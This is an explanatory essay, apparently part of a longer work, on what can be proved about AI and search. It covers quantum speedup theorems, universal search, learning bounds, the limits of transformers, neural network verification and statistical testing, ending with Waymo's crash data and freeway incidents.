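In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether quantum computers could also have a large advantage on random inputs, which almost never contain such a pattern. They made a conjecture about polynomials that, if true, would rule this out for yes-or-no questions. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof on 6 November 2026. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

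The theorem concerns the number of times a computer looks at its input, a long string of bits. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question with T looks. For almost every string, an ordinary computer can then closely estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes, and it needs at most about Tᶜ looks to do so, where c is a fixed number.

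This works because the probability of a yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. The *influence* of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. The theorem guarantees that unless the polynomial is nearly constant, some bit has substantial influence, however long the string is. The ordinary computer reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the result hardly varies. In PSI's example, the polynomial is

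0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The influence of x₄ is 0.25, and no other bit's is above 0.02. Reading x₄ alone removes about 86% of the polynomial's variance.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says the theorem rules out only a kind of quantum speedup that most specialists already doubted. He was replying to some commentators who took it to mean that quantum computers would never outperform ordinary ones. The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm or the simulation of molecules, and it does not cover search problems, where the computer must produce a solution instead of answering yes or no. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that for one such problem, with checkable solutions and a random input, quantum computers need to look at the input exponentially fewer times than ordinary ones. Finding a delivery route is also a search problem,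 so the theorem by itself places no limit on quantum route planners.

A stricter limit applies to yes-or-no questions that have an answer for every possible string, with no promise that the string follows a pattern. Microsoft's *Quantum speedups for unstructured problems* explains that if a quantum computer needs T looks at the string to answer such a question, an ordinary computer needs at most about T⁴, even in the worst case. One of the proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 constructs questions with a gap of nearly this size, and Aaronson notes that this settles how large the advantage can be. These theorems concern the number of looks rather than computing time, so they do not rule out a fast quantum algorithm for an NP-complete problem whose whole description is available to read.

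### Quantum optimisation in 2026

Quantum computers have not yet shown a general advantage in practical optimisation. Kammerlander and colleagues list problems for which there is good evidence of a more than quadratic speedup over the best known ordinary methods. One optimisation problem on the list is optimal polynomial intersection, where the task is to find a low-degree polynomial that passes through as many permitted points as possible. Kammerlander and colleagues warn that speedups usually depend on very specific mathematical structure, which most real-world problems lack. Loading the data and reading out the answer can also use up the time saved.

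*The Quest for Quantum Advantage in Combinatorial Optimization* (Chandarana, Gomez Cadavid and colleagues, 2026) compared five conventional solvers with a hybrid that combined an IBM quantum processor with ordinary search programs, on 20 instances with 156 yes-or-no variables each. The hybrid found the best possible solution on 14 instances and came within 0.33% of it on the rest. But the best conventional solver, running on 64 processor cores, typically needed about 2 seconds to reach the hybrid's best result with 99% probability, compared with 14 to 25 seconds for the hybrid.

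The comparison favoured the quantum processor in some ways. The team built the instances to suit the chip's layout, and their timings leave out several seconds for preparing each quantum circuit and transmitting data. They also didn't test the hybrid with an ordinary program in place of the quantum step, so nobody knows how much that step contributed. They acknowledge their results do not establish a quantum advantage.

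Another approach, the *adiabatic algorithm*, encodes a problem in a physical system whose lowest-energy state represents the best solution. The computer starts in the lowest-energy state of a simple system and slowly changes that system into the one that encodes the problem. If the change is slow enough, the computer stays in the lowest-energy state and ends with the best solution.

But "slow enough" may mean exponentially slow. Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Umesh Vazirani constructed 3-SAT formulas on which the standard version of the algorithm takes exponential time, because almost every path leads towards a setting that satisfies most of the clauses but not all. On other formulas, the adiabatic algorithm does better than simulated annealing, an ordinary method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Aaronson points out that other ordinary methods solve those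 formulas easily.

*Quantum annealers* work on a similar principle. *Quantum Annealing for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a review, finds experimental gains mainly when ordinary computers do extensive preparation first, and says it is still unclear whether annealers have a general advantage.

### Soap films, spaceships and time loops

Physical systems tend towards low energy on their own, so people have proposed using them to solve optimisation problems. In a well-known example, someone dips two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, and the soap film is supposed to connect the pegs by the shortest network, which is NP-hard to find.

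Aaronson tested this with glass plates and copper rods. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network. With more pegs it was less reliable. Dipping the same pegs twice could produce different networks, and sometimes the film did not connect all the pegs. A film can settle into a network that is shorter than any slight variation of it but not the shortest possible, much as a rock can get stuck in a crevice partway down a mountain.

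Another plan uses relativity to shorten the wait. A person would leave a computer running, travel at nearly the speed of light, and return when it has finished. To make a search of 40 trillion years last one year for the traveller, the ship would need about 40 trillion times the energy contained in its own mass. Each extra variable would double that energy, so the fuel needed would grow exponentially even if the traveller's wait stayed at one year.

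Analog computers could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time if they could store and manipulate real numbers with unlimited precision. But physicists have strong reasons to think that a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information, at most about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface. A similar problem affects machines that would take one second for their first step, half a second for their second, and so on. Such a machine would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds and could solve the halting problem. But within 150 steps, its steps would become shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and most physicists think shorter durations have no meaning.

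Some proposals would work if the laws of physics were different. Suppose a computer could receive a setting of a formula's variables from its own future. If the setting satisfies the formula, the computer sends the same setting back. Otherwise, it sends back the next setting in order. If the formula has a solution, the only consistent outcomes are settings that satisfy it, so the computer gets a solution without searching. A small nonlinear term in the equations of quantum mechanics might also let a computer solve hard problems by magnifying tiny differences between states, though it might magnify errors just as quickly. There is no evidence for either possibility.

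Aaronson suggests that physicists might treat the hardness of NP-complete problems as a principle, like the impossibility of perpetual motion. One concrete version concerns networks of 10⁸ nodes. It holds that no physical procedure can decide for every such network whether it contains 10⁷ nodes that all link to one another, even with a one-in-three chance of error and 10⁸⁰ seconds to run. The evidence for the principle is that every known proposal for solving NP-complete problems efficiently either fails or needs unknown physics. This doesn't prove the principle, and a practical algorithm showing that P equals NP would refute it.

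### Levin's universal search

The strongest positive result about search needs only an ordinary computer. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin stated that any problem with quickly checkable solutions has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) notes that he did not indicate how the algorithm works.

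The algorithm, now called *universal search*, runs every possible program at once and checks their outputs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the search as giving each l-bit program a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total time and stopping when the checker accepts an output. If some l-bit program finds an acceptable solution in t steps, universal search finds one in at most about 2ˡ times the sum of t and the time needed to check the solution.

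A simpler version lists the programs and runs them in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, and so on. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second step that remains, and the k-th gets one step in every 2ᵏ.

For the delivery van, the checker makes universal search sound. With unlimited time, the search is also complete, because one of the programs it runs tries every order of stops. The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the number of addresses. So if there is a polynomial-time planner that always finds an acceptable route when one exists, universal search also runs in polynomial time on instances that have an acceptable route, even if nobody ever discovers the planner. But if every planner with that guarantee needs exponential time, so does universal search. Universal search also needs a quick checker, and it never stops on an instance with no acceptable route unless someone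 adds a separate test for such instances.

The constant makes the method impractical, because each extra bit in the program doubles the search time. A useful planner of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of code, would give a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Even if the planner were only 100 bits long and ran in a microsecond, universal search could take 40 quadrillion years.

Hutter found a variant that reduces the factor to 5 and does not need a quick checker. It searches through mathematical proofs until it finds one showing that some program solves the problem within a certain time, then runs the fastest program it has found. Finding the proof adds a fixed amount of time to every run, but that time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so the variant is no more practical.

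Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, asks whether the constant has to be large. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove difficult theorems, which suggests to him that they have an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He also poses a more precise question, still unanswered, of whether every algorithm for colouring networks with three colours can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of networks.

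A search can reduce the constant by giving more time to programs that seem likely to work. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a search that gives each program time in proportion to a probability assigned in advance. If a working planner has probability 1/1,000, the search takes roughly 1,000 times as long as the planner. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a guide to the field, credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants, which reuse parts of programs that solved earlier, simpler problems.

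Training can also supply the probabilities. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) develops guarantees like Levin's for language models, though the proofs differ. A model that has learned to write route planners might assign a working one a probability of 1/10 instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. On an unfamiliar problem, it might assign every working program a probability close to zero, so the search could take longer than trying every solution.

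## What can be proved about a solver that was learned from data?

Mathematicians can prove useful things about learned solvers, but much less than they can about methods that people design. Learning theory can give an upper limit on a program's average error if future instances resemble the training examples. Verification tools can prove that a particular network meets a particular condition. Some researchers have tried to prove that training must fail at certain tasks, but their arguments depend on assumptions that many practical systems do not meet.

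### Designed methods and trained networks

The people who design a method usually have a reason for each step, and they can build a proof from those reasons. For example, the MAX-3SAT program's guarantee of satisfying 7/8 of the clauses follows from its rule for choosing each value, so the guarantee holds for every formula.

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called *weights*. A training program runs the network on examples, measures the errors, changes the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The trained network may work very well, but no training step proves anything about how it behaves on inputs outside the examples.

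A trained network is still a definite mathematical object, so anyone who has the weights can analyse it. But it may have a billion weights, with no explanation of why they have the values they do. Researchers therefore either prove something about the training process or use a computer to analyse the trained network.

### A learning bound

In 1984 Leslie Valiant founded the theory of *probably approximately correct* learning. Suppose the dispatcher wants a rule that predicts from the morning's address list whether a route of at most 120 kilometres exists. A learning program picks a rule from a fixed list of H rules that gives the right answer for all m past days. Assume that past and future days are independent draws from the same distribution.

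1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of days.
2. The probability that a particular bad rule is right on all m past days is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm).
3. There are at most H bad rules, so the probability that any of them is right on all m days is at most H · e^(−εm).
4. This probability is at most δ if m is at least (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many examples, the chosen rule has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being approximately correct, meaning wrong on at most a fraction ε of days.

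Suppose the possible rules are all programs of 1,000 bits. Then H is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln H is about 693. For an error of at most 5% with 99% probability, the program needs (693 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 14,000, days of records. At 300 delivery days a year, these would take 47 years to collect. If the rule fits in 100 bits, five years of records are enough.

The bound holds for any distribution of delivery days, but only if future days come from the same distribution as past ones. It doesn't provide a fast way to find the rule, and trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs is impossible.

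For large networks, the bound is usually useless. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million, and the same guarantee would need more than 440 million examples. With 50,000 examples, the upper bound on the error is about 44,000%. Yet networks of this size can learn from 50,000 photographs and misclassify fewer than 10% of new ones.

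The bound is so loose because it allows for every possible setting of the weights, while training tends to find settings that work on new data. Researchers have tried to replace the number of settings with better measures, but in 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed why this is difficult. They trained standard image classifiers on photographs with labels chosen at random from ten categories, and the networks learned these labels almost perfectly. On new photographs with random labels, any classifier is wrong about 90% of the time. A bound that depends only on a network's layout and training errors would be about the same here as in ordinary training, so it has to allow for about 90% errors in both cases.

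Bounds that also use the weights found in training can be tighter. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a bound of about 16% on the error of a randomised network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The network's measured error was about 3%. Testing a finished network on fresh examples usually gives a much tighter bound, whatever the network's size.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

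Even when the examples contain enough information, finding a rule that fits them may take too long. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of difficulty to argue that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

One theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Each example in the data pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Dr Ingenia needs a program of at most K bits that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random choice would, and knows that one exists. The margin can be as small as 1/nᵈ, where n is the number of bits that describe a situation and d is any fixed number. The theorem is that no polynomial-time method can reliably find such a program,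 under the usual assumption that fast programs cannot solve NP-hard problems even with random choices.

The proof starts from a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. Suppose we have a set of examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1, and we know that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard.

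Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it Hirahara's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the results on new examples. If any result clearly beat guessing, a short program that predicts every label must exist, and if none did, there almost certainly isn't one. The learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

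Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves unlike a human in exponentially many situations. They say that if a system seems human-like, its users have not tested it critically enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the step where the learning method receives Hirahara's examples. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, and Hirahara's examples may not resemble anything a person has ever done. The proof works only if the method must succeed on every distribution that a fast program can sample from.

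The same proof would show that a program cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the formula might have only two variables per clause and be easy to solve.

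Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. Perfect data make Dr Ingenia's task easier than an engineer's, but having to handle arbitrary distributions makes it harder.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour. One possible approach uses the fact that people can follow algorithms, including cryptographic ones whose outputs look random. Nobody could feasibly learn such an algorithm from its inputs and outputs alone. But people usually do long calculations on paper, and learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. The proof would also have to cover learning methods that happen to suit the data, as convolutional networks suit photographs.

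Guerzhoy acknowledges that none of this proves that human behaviour is easy to learn. He adds an argument from evolution in a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026). If a physical process produced humans, and producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is weaker than his reply to the proof, because intractability describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, whereas evolution produced brains of limited size over billions of years. The theorem also covers only learning from recorded examples of human behaviour, which is not how evolution produced humans.

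### Good networks that training cannot find

Sometimes a good network exists but no training algorithm can reliably produce it. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2021) proved this for a type of problem that arises in medical scanning. An MRI scanner often takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many images fit the measurements. A common way to choose among them is to describe each image by a list of numbers and pick the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of absolute values.

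A version with two unknowns shows how training can fail. Suppose the scanner measures y = a·x₁ + b·x₂, where a and b are positive, and the aim is to find the solution with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂|. If a is larger than b, the solution is x₁ = y/a and x₂ = 0. If b is larger, it is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = y/b. If a and b are equal, both solutions are correct. A tiny network can compute either formula, so a perfect network always exists.

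But suppose the training algorithm can read only finitely many decimal places of a and b, with no fixed limit on how many. Even if every digit so far is consistent with a = b = 1, it must eventually stop and choose a network. Either number could still be slightly larger than 1, and in one of those cases the chosen network will give a completely wrong answer. Choosing by coin toss gives the right network only half the time.

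The full theorem covers any number of digits K above 2. For each K, there are problems for which accurate networks exist, but no algorithm has a probability above 1/2 of computing one that is correct to K digits. For the same problems, an algorithm can reach K − 1 digits but may need arbitrarily many training examples, and it can reach K − 2 digits with very few.

This theorem depends on the data being inexact. Faster computers would not help, and neither would a machine that could solve the halting problem, because the difficulty is a lack of information. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* describes an experiment in which the errors of two kinds of network stayed at about 0.30 and 0.26 even as the data became more precise.

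Extra knowledge about the problem can remove the barrier. In the two-variable example, if a and b always differ by at least 0.01, a few digits are enough to choose the right network. For medical images, the useful condition is that two different images of the expected kind never give nearly the same measurements. If they did, any accurate method would be *unstable*, meaning a tiny change in the measurements could change the image completely. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved that when the condition holds, as it typically does in MRI, an algorithm can compute networks that are both accurate and stable.

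*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a similar result for classification. For many simple problems, a trained network with a fixed layout will be either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist. The result depends on the assumption that the layout is fixed.

### Systems that can and cannot be predicted

Colbrook later studied which changing systems a program can learn to predict from observations. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024; published in Nature Communications in 2026), a system moves from state x to state F(x) at each step, and the program sees examples of x and F(x) without knowing F. It looks for measurements g for which g(F(x)) ≈ λ · g(x), where λ is a fixed number. If λ is 0.9, the measurement shrinks by about 10% at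 each step, while complex values of λ describe oscillations. The program aims to find all the possible values of λ, which describe the system's long-term trends and cycles.

Colbrook and colleagues describe two classes of system for which no learning method can do this reliably, even with unlimited data. The first is continuous, reversible systems on a disc that preserve area, for which a program cannot tell when it has enough data. The second is smooth, reversible systems on a line segment, for which a program cannot reliably distinguish temporary behaviour from lasting behaviour. The proofs construct systems that agree with the data a method has seen but behave differently elsewhere. Making random choices doesn't help much, because no method can have more than a 50% chance of converging to the right answer for every system in the class.

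Learning becomes possible if the program is given two facts: that the system preserves volume, as an ideal frictionless system does, and a limit on how far apart two nearby states can move in one step. Colbrook and colleagues can relax the first condition in many cases with friction. With both facts, their algorithm converges to the right values of λ and gives error bounds along the way. With only one, a program may have to use unlimited data on a fixed set of measurements before adding more measurements, so it cannot simply improve as one data set grows.

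Whether these theorems apply to a particular system therefore depends on what people already know about it. The 50% limit applies to the least favourable systems in a class and does not predict how often machine learning succeeds in practice.

Colbrook and colleagues tested their approach on monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. They found 17 patterns with small error bounds, including the yearly cycle and a slow decline concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas. For forecasts more than a month ahead, their method separated ice from open water better than IceNet, a deep-learning model, and SEAS5, a leading physical model. It trained in under a second on a laptop, while IceNet needed more than a day on a graphics processor. Forecast accuracy is still an empirical result, since nobody can prove that the Arctic will keep following the same rule.

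In its announcement of the work, the University of Cambridge suggests that the same instability may explain why chatbots make up facts. The paper contains no theorem about this, only an analogy between a sentence that grows word by word and a chaotic system in which small differences build up.

### Fixed computation per token

Most language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that this design limits the tasks a model can do. They estimate that producing the next token takes about N² · d operations, where N is the number of tokens so far and d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each one. This count does not depend on how hard the question is. On their computer, a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token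 prompt, whether the prompt asked it to explain renewable energy or solve an equation.

Their theorem states that a model must go wrong if a prompt contains a task that needs about n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. In the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns. They conclude that language models also cannot check one another's work on such tasks.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision, which produces a single token, can do only what a certain kind of circuit with a fixed number of layers can do. If a standard conjecture is true, one pass cannot always follow a long shell game, in which someone repeatedly swaps five cups and the model has to say where the ball ends up.

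But a model can write down intermediate results, such as the order of the cups after each swap, and each token it writes adds another pass of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve every problem in P. This shows that suitable weights exist, though training may not produce them. The theorem of Sikka and Sikka therefore depends on the assumption that the whole answer takes no more computation than a fixed number of passes.

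Sikka and Sikka doubt that written reasoning solves the problem, because each pass is still limited and models can write only a limited number of tokens. However, many small steps can add up to a large computation. The token limit is real, but any computer with a deadline has a similar limit. They also cite experiments by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so writing it out may exceed the token limit. A model that can run code needs only to write a program of a few lines that prints the moves.

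Their examples have further problems:

- **Matrix multiplication.** The usual method takes about n³ steps for two n × n matrices. But a prompt that lists both matrices contains at least 2n² numbers, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is already more than n³.
- **Checking a product.** This can be much quicker than multiplying. To test whether A × B = C, a program can choose a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. A wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2, so 20 tests reduce the chance of missing an error to about one in a million. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this method in the 1970s.
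- **Checking a shortest tour.** Sikka and Sikka estimate that this means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes for 20 cities, but only because they rule out bounds and other shortcuts. Concorde used bounds to prove that a tour of 81,998 bars was the shortest.

Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together, or models combined with more rigorous methods, can do more. A language model that sends 40 addresses to a conventional planner is not limited by the computation in its own passes, because the planner does the search.

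Other proofs that language models must make things up use an argument like Turing's to show that every model errs on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges caution in drawing practical conclusions from such theorems, because an infinite set of inputs can still have a very small probability. For example, infinitely many possible prompts are longer than a billion characters, but users may never enter one.

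### Verifying a finished network

*Formal verification* tries to prove that a trained network's outputs meet a condition for every input in some region. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers built a version from 45 small networks that turn five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, into scores for five possible instructions. One condition is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. For image classifiers, the usual condition is *robustness*, meaning that no small change to the pixels of a given image alters the network's answer.

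Many networks are made of simple units called *ReLUs*, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the condition to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate shows only that the total is at most 2. The verifier can split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and the total is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the total is also at most 1, so the condition holds in both cases.

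With k units there may be up to 2ᵏ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a condition is NP-complete. A short translation from 3-SAT shows why it is so hard. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and let its output be the sum of these terms:

- For each clause, add ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up x for each plain variable and 1 − x for each "not x". This is zero only if s is at least 1.
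- For each variable, add x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

No term is negative, so the output can reach zero only if some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Proving that the output is always above zero therefore means proving that the formula has no solution. Agarwal's argument about certifying alignment relies on the worst-case hardness of this problem, but networks from ordinary training may be easier to verify than ones built to encode logical formulas.

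Modern tools calculate bounds on each unit's output, improve them by optimisation, and split the problem into cases only where necessary. They often run on graphics processors, and give no answer if they run out of time. In the 2025 round of the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition, eight teams tested their tools on 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. The competition's problems have ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of the conditions for VGG-16 allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves far fewer cases to consider.

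Proofs are much harder to obtain for larger changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best methods can prove for about 35% of test images that a network's answer is correct and stays the same when each colour value changes by up to about 3% of its full range. These networks were specially trained to be easier to verify, and they classify only a little over half of the unaltered images correctly, compared with more than 95% for ordinary networks.

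Robustness also doesn't make an answer correct. A network that labels every photograph "cat" is perfectly robust. The dispatcher would want a proof that a learned route planner returns a route of at most 120 kilometres whenever one exists. A verifier would have to show, for every set of distances the planner might be given, that if the planner fails to return such a route, no order of the 40 stops is short enough.

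## Can statistics put a ceiling on how often a system fails?

Testing can put a ceiling on how often a system fails. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works, so the same calculation applies to a sorting program and to a neural network with a billion weights. But the ceiling holds only if the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use, and showing that a failure rate is very low takes more testing than anyone can do.

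### The rule of three

Suppose a route planner passes 3,000 tests in a row. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a planner that rarely fails can easily do this. Assume the tests are independent and the planner fails each one with the same probability p.

1. The planner passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is about e^(−pn).
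2. This probability equals 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3.
3. A planner with a failure rate above 3/n therefore had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record.

For 3,000 tests, 3/n is one in 1,000, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the planner fails less than about once in 1,000 cases. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

The 95% describes the method, not the planner. Whatever a system's true failure rate, the rule has at most a 5% chance of producing a ceiling that is too low. This no longer holds if someone chooses which results to report. If a firm tests 20 planners that each fail once in 1,000 cases, about one will pass all 3,000 tests by luck, and a report on that planner alone would mislead the buyer.

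Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the number of perfect tests needed from 3,000 to about 4,600, but making the ceiling ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. A single failure in the 3,000 tests raises the ceiling to about one in 630.

At 300 delivery days a year, the dispatcher would need ten years to collect 3,000 real tests. A computer could run the planner on 3,000 simulated days in minutes, but the result would apply only to days like the simulated ones.

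### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. The requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

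By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for 1,000. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

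A tester could also start from a prior belief and update it. Littlewood and Strigini show that this doesn't help a tester who starts with no relevant knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, the tester should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. To give it even odds of surviving another billion hours, the tester would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

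Strong prior evidence would shorten the testing, but it is hard to get. Suppose a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects. If we began with no knowledge of its success rate, the probability that it succeeds on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing.

Finding and fixing bugs makes software more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also mention a study that found about a third of the bugs in large systems each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix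 can also introduce a new bug, so a long perfect record for the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

Butler and Finelli found that testing takes far less time in one case, when a system receives few inputs and a tester can run it much faster than real time. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second may fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years.

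A route planner is a system of this kind. If each simulated delivery day took a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers could run three billion of them in three and a half days, and a checker could measure every route. The dispatcher would then have a ceiling of one failure in a billion simulated days. To apply that ceiling to real days, someone would have to know that the simulator produces extremely rare events about as often as they really happen, which a few years of delivery records can't show.

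### Waymo's driving record

Car crashes are common enough to measure directly. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes crash data for its cars in five US metropolitan areas. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in about 180 injury crashes, which Waymo calculates is 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. With this many crashes, the plausible range for the reduction due to chance is only about 79% to 85%.

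The human rate is an estimate from police reports. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises it to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison is with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

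Serious crashes are rarer, so there is less evidence about them. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars had no such crashes in three of the five areas. The table applies the rule of three to those areas, with all rates per million miles.

| Area | Miles driven | Serious crashes | Ceiling on Waymo's rate | Human rate |
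|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists all three as a 100% reduction, but the Atlanta record is too short to show that the cars there are safer than people. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes on average over that distance, and a 15% chance of having none.

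An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo had the higher rate only in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a different type of crash and extend to June 2026.

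All of this evidence comes from a limited range of conditions. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The company's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cities in the data get almost no snow.

### The freeway closures

In May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into stretches of freeway closed for construction. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and resumed them in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In between, it carried out a recall and updated the software to handle construction and emergency closures better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

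Three cars entered another construction closure, on Route 101 south of San Francisco, on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. The company said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

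The ban is consistent with the crash record. A car that drives into a work zone without hitting anything may put workers in great danger, but it doesn't add to the crash count. Closures are also a tiny part of all driving, so a system can handle them badly and still perform very well on average.

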